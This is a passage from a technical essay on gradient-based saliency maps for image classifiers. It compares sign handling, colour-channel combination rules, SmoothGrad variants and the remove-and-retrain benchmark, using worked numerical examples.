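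With two classes, an input value passes the comparison exactly when raising it raises the probability of the predicted class. With more classes, the comparison is much stricter, perhaps too strict. The probability rises whenever the predicted class's derivative exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes, but the active map requires it to be at least as large as every other derivative, including those of classes with probabilities near zero. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 and a derivative of 0.5, a class with a probability of 0.001 has a derivative of 0.6, and the other classes have derivatives of 0. The weighted average is about 0.45, so brightening the pixel would raise the predicted class's probability, but the active map leaves the pixel blank.

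Llorente and colleagues found the new maps sharper than the absolute-value map, but cautioned that a noisier map might be more faithful to the network. The new maps also did better in their deletion tests, where the simple positive and negative versions sometimes outperformed the active and inactive ones.

In a colour image, each channel of a pixel has its own derivative, so the same pixel can appear in both the positive and negative maps. A pixel with derivatives of +0.6 for red and −0.6 for green gets 0.6 in both. Most pixels seem to overlap in this way. Llorente and colleagues report that each kind of map is non-zero at about 80% of pixels, so at least 60% must appear in both. They describe the maps as showing which pixels to brighten and which to darken, but for a pixel in both maps, these instructions are useful only if we go back to the individual channels.

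### Throwing negative derivatives away

Some methods keep only positive gradients, and guided backpropagation is the best known of them. It changes the backward pass at every ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which applies the method to heart recordings, gives the usual reason, that the explanation should focus on features that increase the network's activation.

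Guided backpropagation differs from computing the input gradient and keeping its positive part. For example, if the score is S = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) and the pixel value is x = 0.5, both units are active and the derivative is 2 − 3 = −1, so raising x by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. The positive part of the derivative is 0. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient passed back to the second unit and keeps the positive gradient passed back to the first, which gives +2, the opposite sign to the pixel's real effect.

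A map from guided backpropagation can still contain negative values, because the last step back to the image multiplies the gradient by the first layer's weights, and no ReLU follows. For S = ReLU(1 − 2x) at x = 0.1, the gradient arriving at the unit is +1 and passes through, and the weight of −2 turns it into −2. A separate dispute, over randomised networks, concerns whether guided maps depend at all on what a network has learned.

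Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, review the reasons for discarding negative gradients. The argument for doing so in guided backpropagation is that these gradients come from neurons that are inactive for the target class. Grad-CAM also removes negative values, on the grounds that they may belong to other categories in the image.

Both reasons are more convincing inside the network than at the pixels. After a ReLU, an activation cannot be negative and 0 means the unit has detected nothing, so there is a natural baseline. If a unit is active and its derivative is negative, the feature it has detected lowers the score, at least locally. But a pixel value of 0 means black, which is not the absence of a feature. The dark ball is blank in the positive map, even though the picture contains no other object that its negative derivatives could belong to.

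Cutting a map off at zero also assumes that zero separates the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, question this assumption. They trained networks on logical formulas and included inputs that they knew could not affect the answer. Many attribution methods gave these irrelevant inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied strongly. Logical formulas are very different from photographs, but the result is a reason not to treat every positive value as relevant and every other value as irrelevant.

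Huang and Liu reply that negative gradients mark relevant pixels too. They cite a benchmark in which the gradient's magnitude appeared to be far more informative than its direction, and work on satellite images in which negative gradients helped to explain the predictions. They also cite a hypothesis that negative gradients form around important features and complement the positive ones. This hypothesis fits the example of the ball, where positive and negative gradients lie on opposite sides of the same edge. Huang and Liu are clearly right if the map is meant to show where the score is sensitive.

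### Computing with signs alone

A derivative can also be negative only because of the exact sizes of the numbers in one image, so its sign may not be robust. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (Atkey and Perera, 2025) addresses this by running the backward pass on four symbols (+, −, 0 and ?) instead of numbers. Signs multiply by the usual rules, so − times − is +. The sum of two positive terms is +, but the sum of a positive and a negative term is ?, because without the sizes we can't tell which is larger.

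Their example is a program that scores a grid of nine numbers, x₁ to x₉, numbered row by row:

score = x₅ − (x₁ + x₃ + x₇ + x₉) + x₄x₆ − x₅x₂

They run it on a grid with the rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 4) and (1, 7, 1), for which the score is 3. The signs are:

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | − | − | − |
| Centre | + | ? | + |
| Bottom | − | 0 | − |

The centre cell, x₅, adds to the score directly and lowers it through the product with x₂. Its ordinary derivative is 1 − x₂, which is −1 here, so a signed map would show the centre as negative. If x₂ were 0.5, the derivative would be +0.5, even though every number in the grid would still be positive. The centre has a question mark because its sign depends on the sizes of the inputs. The other entries hold for any inputs with the same signs.

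Atkey and Perera demonstrate this within a theory of programming languages and do not apply it to an image classifier. It would probably be of little use for a deep network, where a pixel usually affects the score along a huge number of paths with positive and negative weights, so most entries would be question marks. But it shows that an ordinary signed map does not distinguish a stable sign from one that a modest change in a neighbouring pixel would reverse.

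### Choosing an option

The signed map is a good choice when brighter has the same meaning in every image. This is true of white digits on a black background and of CT scans, where brightness reflects how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. The caption should explain that a positive value means the score would rise if that pixel were brighter. Separate positive and negative maps are a reasonable alternative if a single colour scale would be hard to read, particularly when the signed map is drawn in shades of grey, which shows zero as mid-grey. If the input image is grey-scale, no pixel appears in both maps. The positive map alone is suitable only for someone who just wants to know where brightening would raise the score.

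In most collections of photographs, the same kind of object may be lighter or darker than its surroundings, so the absolute map is the better default for them. The sign still correctly describes the effect of a small change in one photograph, but viewers tend to read it as support or opposition, and map colours that swap from one photograph to the next encourage that mistake. Viewers who do want to know about support or opposition need contributions, computed against a baseline they can defend, because an absolute map doesn't show either and a signed map is misleading.

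Anyone planning to edit the image needs the sign, whatever the polarity. The baseline is also no longer arbitrary, because each pixel's new value serves as the baseline. Painting the dark pixel white would change its contribution to the score by −2 × 0.9 = −1.8, and painting it black would change it by −2 × (−0.1) = +0.2. These predictions are exact for S = −2x but only approximate for a real network, so it is worth running the network once on the edited image to measure the actual change in the score.

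## Combining the colour channels

Once we have decided what to do with the sign, we need a formula, or channel rule, that turns a pixel's three derivatives into one value. If g_R, g_G and g_B are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a pixel, the usual rules are:

- Max rule: max(|g_R|, |g_G|, |g_B|), the largest absolute derivative.
- Sum rule: |g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|, the total of the absolute derivatives.
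- L2 rule: √(g_R² + g_G² + g_B²), the length of the three derivatives taken as a vector.
- Signed sum: g_R + g_G + g_B, in which opposite signs cancel.

We can also skip this step and draw a separate map for each channel.

The max rule is traditional but not universal. In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente and colleagues concede that it may seem arbitrary, but say that almost every later paper on saliency maps follows it. That overstates the agreement, since the "VanillaGrad" method in *AGOP as Explanation* uses the sum rule. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no consensus in the literature. They tried ten rules, four of which set negative values to zero before combining the channels, and reported whichever rule worked best for each explanation method and each measure of accuracy.

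The three invented pixels from earlier show how much depends on the rule:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Max rule | Sum rule | L2 rule | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.849 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.866 | +1.5 |
| C | −0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Order | | C, A, B | B, A, C | C, B, A | B, C, A (by size) |

No two rules give the same order, but the max, sum and L2 rules can disagree only to a limited extent. The sum of the three absolute derivatives is at least as large as the largest of them and at most three times as large, and the L2 value lies in between. If one pixel's largest derivative is more than three times another's in absolute value, all three rules therefore rank it higher. Switching between them can reorder only pixels of roughly similar saliency, like these. The signed sum has no such limit, because derivatives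 of opposite sign can cancel to 0 however large they are.

### What the max, sum and L2 rules measure

Suppose we may change one pixel slightly and want to move the score as far as possible. To first order, the score changes by

g_R δ_R + g_G δ_G + g_B δ_B

where δ_R, δ_G and δ_B are the changes in the three channels. The best result depends on what counts as a slight change.

- Every channel may move by up to ε. We raise each channel with a positive derivative by ε and lower each channel with a negative derivative by ε. All the terms are then positive, and the score rises by ε times the value of the sum rule.
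- The colour may move a Euclidean distance of up to ε, so that δ_R² + δ_G² + δ_B² ≤ ε². The change in the score equals the length of the gradient times the length of the move times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when we move in the direction of the gradient, which gives ε times the value of the L2 rule.
- The changes in the channels may total ε, so that |δ_R| + |δ_G| + |δ_B| ≤ ε. Every bit of change has the most effect in the channel with the largest absolute derivative, so we spend all of it there and gain ε times the value of the max rule. The result is the same if we may change only one channel, by up to ε.

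Reversing the changes lowers the score by the same amount. With ε = 0.1, the largest gains are:

| What may change | Best change at A | Gain at A | Gain at B | Gain at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel by 0.1 | red +0.1, green −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The colour by a distance of 0.1 | red +0.071, green −0.071 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.09 |
| The channels by 0.1 in total | red +0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

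Research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network fail, uses the same algebra. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the training loss by ε times the "dual norm" of the gradient. The dual norm is the largest gain per unit of change, so it depends on how we measure the size of the change. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) covers the Euclidean case, and connects a limit of ε on the change to each value with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that uses only the signs of the derivatives. Both papers consider changes to a whole image, but the argument also holds for a single pixel, with a class score in place of the loss.

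Fel is right that the max rule is the ℓ∞ norm of the derivatives, but it follows from an ℓ1 limit on the pixel's change, which limits the total change across the channels. The sum rule is the ℓ1 norm of the derivatives and follows from an ℓ∞ limit, which limits the change in each channel separately.

We can now fill a gap in the argument of Simonyan and colleagues, who wanted to find the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. If we measure a change by its total over the channels, then to first order the smallest change that raises the score by a given amount is that amount divided by the max rule's value at the pixel. Raising the score by 0.06 takes a total change of 0.1 at A, 0.12 at B and 0.067 at C, so the max rule gives the order they wanted. If we instead measure a change by the largest change in any one channel, the same rise takes 0.05 at A, 0.04 at B and 0.067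 at C, and B comes first instead of C.

The max rule measures a change in a pixel by its total across the three channels, which is an odd measure for a photograph. Slightly stronger light raises all three channels together, so the total is three times as large as for the same rise in red alone. The max rule therefore ranks pixels like B, where the score depends on brightness, rather low. The sum rule favours them because it treats a shift in all three channels as no larger than the same shift in one. The L2 rule falls between the two.

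All these readings hold only to first order. The sum rule may be the first to become inaccurate as ε grows, because moving every channel by ε can move the colour a distance of 1.73ε. Suppose the score near pixel A is S = 0.6d − 3d², where d is red minus green, and red and green start out equal. The derivatives are +0.6 and −0.6, as in the table. Raising red by 0.1 raises the score by 0.03 instead of the predicted 0.06. If we also lower green by 0.1, the score returns to its starting value instead of rising by the predicted 0.12.

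Pixel values also have a maximum and a minimum. If pixel A is bright yellow, with red and green both at 1, neither channel can increase. Lowering green by 0.1 raises the score by 0.06, and lowering red by 0.1 reduces it by 0.06, but no permitted change of 0.1 per channel changes the score by 0.12. The max rule therefore gives the correct value for this pixel, while the sum rule gives twice that value.

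### Equal shifts and the signed sum

The signed sum measures the response to an equal shift of all three channels. It is useful for a signed map of brightness but misses pixel A completely. A network that distinguishes ripe tomatoes from unripe ones might depend mainly on pixels like A.

The signed sum is correct for a grey image stored in three channels. An X-ray has one brightness value per pixel, but people who reuse a network built for photographs often copy that value into red, green and blue. The image stays grey only if all three channels change by the same amount, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to the original grey value is g_R + g_G + g_B. These must be derivatives with respect to the pixel values before normalisation, which may divide each channel by a different constant. If a pixel in the X-ray had the derivatives of A, making it slightly brighter or darker would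 not affect the score, but the sum rule would give it 1.2.

To find out how much the signed sum hides, we can compute a cancellation ratio at each pixel:

|g_R + g_G + g_B| / (|g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|)

The ratio is 0 at A, where the derivatives cancel completely, and 1 at B and C, where there is no cancellation. If it is close to 1 across the image, the signed sum and the sum rule give the same map apart from the sign. For comparison, three derivatives of equal size with random signs would average 0.5, since two of the eight sign patterns give 1 and the other six give 1/3. Llorente and colleagues' finding that at least 60% of pixels appear in both the positive and the negative map suggests that some cancellation is normal.

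*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to explain video classifiers. The method estimates how much each small patch of a frame contributes to the class score by adding signed terms from the network's blocks (groups of layers) and from the channels within each block. A patch's score can be near 0 because the patch has no effect or because large terms cancel. The method multiplies each patch's score by the square of the ratio, so a patch with a ratio of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its score.

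Whether this improves their maps depends on the test. When they covered parts of the video with its average colour, a weaker version of the weighting generally did better. When they removed the patches from the input, the weaker version ranked frames better but patches within frames worse. I don't expect such weighting to help with colour channels, because it would erase pixels like A, whose derivatives cancel for a good reason.

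### Taking absolute values at the right moment

For the max and sum rules, we have to take the absolute values before combining the channels. If we take the maximum first, C gets max(−0.9, 0, 0) = 0, although its derivative is the largest of the three pixels in absolute value. Taking the absolute value afterwards doesn't fix this, because a pixel with derivatives of −0.9, −0.2 and −0.1 would get 0.1 instead of 0.9. If we add the channels first, A gets |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 instead of 1.2. The L2 rule avoids the problem because squaring removes the signs.

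*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) gives the max rule correctly in the text but leaves out the absolute value in its summary table of methods, so a reader could easily copy the mistake from the table.

If we make separate positive and negative maps, the order of the steps matters for the sum rule. In the positive map, A has a value of 0.6 if we set negative derivatives to 0 before adding the channels, and 0 if we do it afterwards. With the max rule, we get the same positive map whether we set them to 0 before or after taking the maximum. Separating the signs before adding also lets us recover both the sum rule and the signed sum later. The positive map then has values of 0.6, 1.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and the negative map has 0.6, 0 and 0.9. Adding the two maps gives the sum rule, and subtracting the negative map from the positive one gives the signed sum.

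A map that contrasts two classes requires subtracting one class's derivatives from the other's before applying the channel rule. Suppose a pixel's derivatives are (0.6, −0.6, 0) for "gazelle" and (−0.6, 0.6, 0) for "antelope". The L2 rule gives 0.849 for both classes, and subtracting them leaves 0. Subtracting the derivatives first gives (1.2, −1.2, 0), with an L2 value of 1.70, which correctly shows that the pixel strongly affects the choice between the two animals. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) follows this order for language models, where the contrast is between two possible next words.

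### Rotating the colour axes

Red, green and blue are only one way to describe a colour. We could replace red and green with

u = (red + green)/√2 and v = (green − red)/√2

and leave blue as it is. This rotates the red and green axes by 45 degrees. If we also adjust the network's first layer to undo the rotation, every prediction stays the same, and the derivatives rotate along with the axes. The values of the rules before and after the rotation are:

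| Pixel | New derivatives (u, v, blue) | Max rule | Sum rule | L2 rule | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −0.849, 0 | 0.6 → 0.849 | 1.2 → 0.849 | 0.849 → 0.849 | 0 → −0.849 |
| B | 0.707, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.707 | 1.5 → 1.207 | 0.866 → 0.866 | 1.5 → 1.207 |
| C | −0.636, 0.636, 0 | 0.9 → 0.636 | 0.9 → 1.273 | 0.9 → 0.9 | −0.9 → 0 |

C falls from first place to last under the max rule and rises from last to first under the sum rule. The L2 values don't change, because a rotation preserves lengths.

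This is the best argument for the L2 rule, but it doesn't cover every change of colour space. Converting to YCbCr, which JPEG files use, stretches the axes by different amounts as well as rotating them, so it changes the L2 values. Euclidean distance between RGB values is also only a rough guide to how different two colours look.

We can derive a better rule in the same way from a better measure of distance. Suppose a change in green counts as twice as large as an equal change in red or blue. The size of a change is then √(δ_R² + 4δ_G² + δ_B²), and the matching rule is √(g_R² + g_G²/4 + g_B²). This rule gives 0.67 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.9 for C.

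### Keeping the channels apart

Keeping a separate map for each channel loses no information, and it is worth the extra space when the channels have different meanings. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) computes such maps for a network that outlines brain lesions using two kinds of MRI scan, FLAIR and MPRAGE. In the FLAIR maps, positive derivatives gathered inside the lesion and at its edges, and negative ones around it. The pattern was reversed in the MPRAGE maps.

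This is probably because these lesions usually look bright on FLAIR and dark on MPRAGE. A signed sum of the two maps would cancel much of this pattern, and the max rule would discard both the sign of each value and the scan it came from.

For photographs, two maps may be easier to read than three. One shows the response to brightness, |g_R + g_G + g_B|/√3, and the other shows the response to changes of colour at constant brightness, taking brightness as the plain average of the channels. The squares of the two values add up to the square of the L2 value, so the colour response is

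√(g_R² + g_G² + g_B² − (g_R + g_G + g_B)²/3)

A has a brightness response of 0 and a colour response of 0.849. The values are 0.866 and 0 for B, and 0.52 and 0.73 for C. A and B have almost the same L2 value, but the two maps show that the score responds to colour at A and to brightness at B.

### Adding contributions with their signs

Gradient × input requires combining the channels differently, because its values are contributions to the score. Suppose pixel A has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With a black baseline, the contributions are 0.6 × 0.8 = +0.48 for red, −0.6 × 0.7 = −0.42 for green and 0 for blue. Their signed sum is +0.06. In a linear model, the score would fall by exactly this amount if we replaced the pixel with black. Adding the absolute values gives 0.90, which is not the effect of any such replacement.

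Opposite signs should cancel here because the baseline fixes the direction of the change. Going from black to the pixel's current colour raises both red and green, and their effects on the score oppose each other. With plain derivatives, we could raise red and lower green, so that the effects added up.

Adding the three channels with their signs also preserves completeness, the property that the contributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) rely on the same property for text in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, where they study which words help a language model predict a reader's brain activity. To score a word that the model splits into several pieces, called tokens, they add the tokens' scores.

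For language models, *GlobEnc* (2022) instead multiplies each derivative by its input value and then applies the L2 rule to the products. For pixel A this would give 0.64. Such a value may still be useful for ranking words, but it has no sign and is no longer an amount of the score.

The signed sum of contributions doesn't depend on the colour axes either. After the rotation above, pixel A has u = 1.061 and v = −0.071, and its contributions are 0 × 1.061 = 0 and −0.849 × −0.071 = +0.06, so the total is the same as before. Stretching the axes would change the result of the L2 rule but not this sum, as long as we convert the baseline in the same way.

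### Inputs with many channels

With n channels, the sum rule can give up to n times the value of the max rule, and the L2 rule up to √n times. For a satellite image with 13 bands, these limits are 13 and 3.6. They are far higher for language models, which represent each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings in the models that Proietti and colleagues used have 2,048 or 3,072 entries. Suppose one word has a single derivative of 0.9 and zeros elsewhere, and another has 2,048 derivatives of 0.01. The max rule gives them 0.9 and 0.01, the sum rule 0.9 and 20.48, and the L2 rule 0.9 and 0.45. The L2 rule seems the most natural choice for embeddings, because their individual axes usually have no agreed meaning. Satellite bands do have one, so it may be better to map them separately. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* uses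 both the sum rule and the L2 rule. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the L2 rule with the mean over the entries. The L2 rule mostly did better when the test was how much worse the prediction became without the highest-ranked words, but neither was clearly better when the test was how well those words alone preserved the prediction.

### Sum, maximum and norm in hidden layers

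The hidden layers of an image classifier also have many channels, often hundreds at each position. Rebuffi and colleagues compared ways of combining them. They imagine inserting a layer that leaves its input unchanged, and ask how much each position in the image would contribute to altering that layer in a training step. The answer depends on the kind of layer:

- If the layer adds a constant to each channel, a position contributes its derivatives. Taking the largest absolute value gives the max rule.
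- If the layer multiplies each channel by a factor, a position contributes each derivative times the channel's activation, which is the hidden-layer version of gradient × input. Rebuffi and colleagues add these products with their signs and describe the sum as a vote among the channels.
- If the layer mixes the channels, a position contributes a whole table of products, one for each pairing of a derivative with an activation. They argue that neither a sum nor a maximum has a clear meaning for such a table, and use its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the L2 value of the derivatives times the L2 value of the activations.

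For two channels with derivatives of 0.6 and −0.6 and activations of 0.5, the maximum is 0.6, the signed sum of the products is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and the norm is 0.849 × 0.707 = 0.6. Rebuffi and colleagues note that the norm is less specific to the chosen class because it highlights positive and negative contributions alike. They therefore tried a selective version that sets the negative products to 0 and takes the L2 norm of the rest, which gives 0.3 in this example.

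The maps were tested with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lands on an object of the chosen class or within 15 pixels of it. The images came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, and the two networks were ResNet50 and VGG16. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6%.

| Value at each position | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute derivative | 83.9% | 86.6% |
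| Signed sum of the derivatives | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Signed sum of derivative × activation | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Norm | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Selective norm | 87.4% | 86.0% |

The signed sum did worst when applied to plain derivatives and very well when applied to contributions, which fits the reasoning above. But the results don't settle the choice between the max, sum and L2 rules for an input gradient. Rebuffi and colleagues did not test the sum of the absolute derivatives, and their norm includes the activations. Each figure also comes from the layer that worked best for that method, which was never the input.

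For 1,000 ImageNet images, they also measured the correlation between the map for the most probable class and the map for the least probable one. With signed sums the correlation was negative, which they attribute to the network having learned opposing relationships between the classes. The max, sum and L2 rules can't reveal this opposition, because all three give two classes identical maps when the derivatives for one are the exact opposites of those for the other.

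## Taking the magnitude before or after averaging several gradients

A single input gradient can change markedly when faint noise alters the image, so many maps combine several gradients. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the absolute maps of ten crops, but averaging over noisy copies of the image is now more common. With either method, we can remove the signs before or after averaging, and the choice can move a pixel from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

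### How SmoothGrad works

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from meaningless local variation in the derivatives. The score of a ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps, and nothing in ordinary training makes the derivatives vary smoothly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is a local average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k g(x + ε_k)

Here g(x + ε_k) is the input gradient for the k-th of n noisy copies of x. The noise ε_k adds to each input value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The formula keeps the signs of the derivatives.

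The usual settings, which Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye, are 50 copies and a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest input values. This much noise seemed to remove speckle while keeping the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. The range depends on how the network encodes its input. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used 15% noise on inputs that ran from −1 to 1, so σ was 0.3. For inputs from 0 to 1, it would have been 0.15.

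This noise level is at least ten times that of the imperceptible noise in their earlier demonstration, so a SmoothGrad map describes how the network behaves across visibly noisy versions of the picture.

### One pair of derivatives, two results

Suppose we make only two noisy copies, and three pixels have these derivatives:

| Pixel | Derivatives in the two copies | Average first, then magnitude | Magnitude first, then average |
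|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | +0.3, +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | +0.9, +0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We can average the gradients from several copies of the image and then take the magnitude, or take the magnitude of each gradient and then average. The two orders give the same value for a pixel only when no two copies give that pixel derivatives of opposite sign. Otherwise, taking magnitudes first gives the larger value.

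Averaging over more copies doesn't make the two results agree. If a derivative varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its signed average over 50 copies has a typical size of about 0.14, which keeps shrinking as we add copies. If the derivative is normally distributed, the average of its absolute values settles at about 0.8.

In a colour image, the max, sum and L2 rules all remove signs. So anyone who applies one of them to each copy and then averages the maps takes the magnitude before averaging, perhaps without noticing.

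Published definitions of SmoothGrad differ on whether to take the absolute value before or after averaging. For colour images, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) follows Smilkov and colleagues and takes it after averaging. Sarpong and Commey take it before averaging. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad as the average of any explanation over noisy copies of the input, so the order depends on whether that explanation already includes an absolute value.

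### The gradient of a smoothed score

The signed average has a precise meaning. Let S̃(x) be the average of the class score S(x + ε) over all possible noise. If we brighten a pixel slightly in every noisy copy, the average score changes by the average of the individual changes. The derivative of the average is therefore the average of the derivatives:

∇S̃(x) = average of ∇S(x + ε)

Sarpong and Commey state the conditions for this, chiefly that the gradient must not grow too fast far from the image. SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from n copies. A value of +0.3 means that raising the pixel by 0.1 in all the copies would raise their average score by about 0.03. We can read signs and apply channel rules as before, but they now describe the smoothed score.

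The average of the absolute derivatives has no such interpretation. Take S = |x − 0.5|, whose graph is a V, and a pixel at the lowest point, x = 0.5. Noise puts half the copies on each side of the V, where the derivatives are −1 and +1. Smoothing rounds off the bottom of the V, so the smoothed score has a slope of 0 there, which matches the signed average. The mean magnitude is 1 at every x, but no smoothing could turn the V into a straight line with a slope of 1. The signed average is 0 because brightening the pixel has no consistent effect in this neighbourhood, but the score is still sensitive to the pixel almost everywhere in it, which the mean magnitude captures.

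SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient, although Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) argue otherwise in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. They write the average as the original gradient plus a series of its higher derivatives, and find no term that smooths. The smoothing comes from adding the terms together. If the gradient varies as cos(kx) and the noise has standard deviation σ, the sum is cos(kx) × exp(−k²σ²/2). A ripple with kσ = 2 shrinks to 14% of its height, while a slower one with kσ = 0.2 keeps 98%.

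### Mean squares and variances

Squaring is another way to remove the sign, and it makes the effect of the order easy to calculate. Let m be the average of a pixel's derivatives over the copies, and write each derivative as g_k = m + d_k. The deviations d_k add up to 0. Squaring gives

g_k² = m² + 2m d_k + d_k²

When we average over the copies, the middle term vanishes and the last one becomes the variance:

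mean of the squares = square of the mean + variance

Three methods correspond to the parts of this identity:

- SmoothGrad is the mean, m.
- SmoothGrad-Squared, in its original definition, is the mean of the squares.
- VarGrad is the variance.

| Pixel | Square of the mean | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (+1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q (+0.3, +0.3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| R (+0.9, +0.7) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

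SmoothGrad gives a score near 0 to a derivative that keeps changing sign, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it a positive score. VarGrad also gives a positive score to a derivative that changes only in size, since derivatives of 0 and 2 have the same variance as −1 and +1. It gives 0 to a constant derivative, however large, so a VarGrad map of a linear model is blank.

Seo and colleagues prove a more general result, that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient at the image itself. For example, the one-pixel score S = ax + bx²/2 has the derivative a + bx + bε at x + ε. Only the last term varies between copies, so the variance is b²σ², which depends on b, the rate at which the derivative changes, but not on a. Their proof assumes a smooth score, which a ReLU network only approximates, but in either case adding a constant to the derivative doesn't change the variance.

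For a single gradient, squares and absolute values rank pixels in the same order, but their averages over several gradients can rank pixels differently. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 1 in one copy out of ten and 0 in the others, and a second has 0.2 in all ten. The second pixel has the higher mean absolute value (0.2 against 0.1), but the first has the higher mean square (0.1 against 0.04), because squaring gives more weight to occasional large derivatives.

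### The remove-and-retrain benchmark

The best-known evidence for squaring gradients before averaging them comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to improve on the deletion test, which overwrites the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the prediction falls. A network may fail on such images only because it has never seen any like them. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

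Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore includes new training:

1. Use a trained network to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a ranking is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should take away information that the new network needs and so lower its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks for each condition, using ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They used 15 noisy copies of each image for the averaged maps. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network.

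The accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels were:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The plain gradient did worse than random, and SmoothGrad did worse still. The Birdsnap networks were almost as accurate without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest as they were with intact images. Accuracy on ImageNet showed the same contrast between the plain gradient (66.75%) and the methods that square the gradients before averaging (11.09%) or take their variance (10.41%).

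The sign is part of the explanation. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed value of the plain gradient, so those with large negative derivatives were removed last. Squaring a single gradient made it slightly better than random. This supports dropping the sign, but the gain was small compared with that of SmoothGrad-Squared.

SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared differ in two ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. SmoothGrad ranks pixels by the signed average of the gradients, while SmoothGrad-Squared discards the signs by squaring the gradients before averaging. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of SmoothGrad would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include this ranking.

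Hooker and colleagues also observed that the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient for many images. By the identity above, variance then makes up most of SmoothGrad-Squared, which would explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed so similarly. The small mean may also help explain SmoothGrad's failure. Even if a pixel's true average is 0, the average of 15 derivatives will typically differ from 0 by about a quarter of their standard deviation, so much of the pixel ranking could be leftover noise.

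### Objections to retraining

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. If two regions contain the same information and the original network used only one, removing that region may not lower the retrained network's accuracy, because the retrained network can learn to use the other. A faithful map would then score poorly.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map removes the object, but the new network can still tell the side from the position of the hole. Accuracy therefore stays high, which makes the good map look bad. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies have traced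 such problems to using a fixed replacement value.

This leak may partly explain why plain gradients did worse than random pixels, whose positions contain no information about the class. It can't easily explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, because a leak would raise the new network's accuracy. Rong and colleagues propose a variant, ROAD, which needs no retraining and fills the holes so that their outline is hard to detect.

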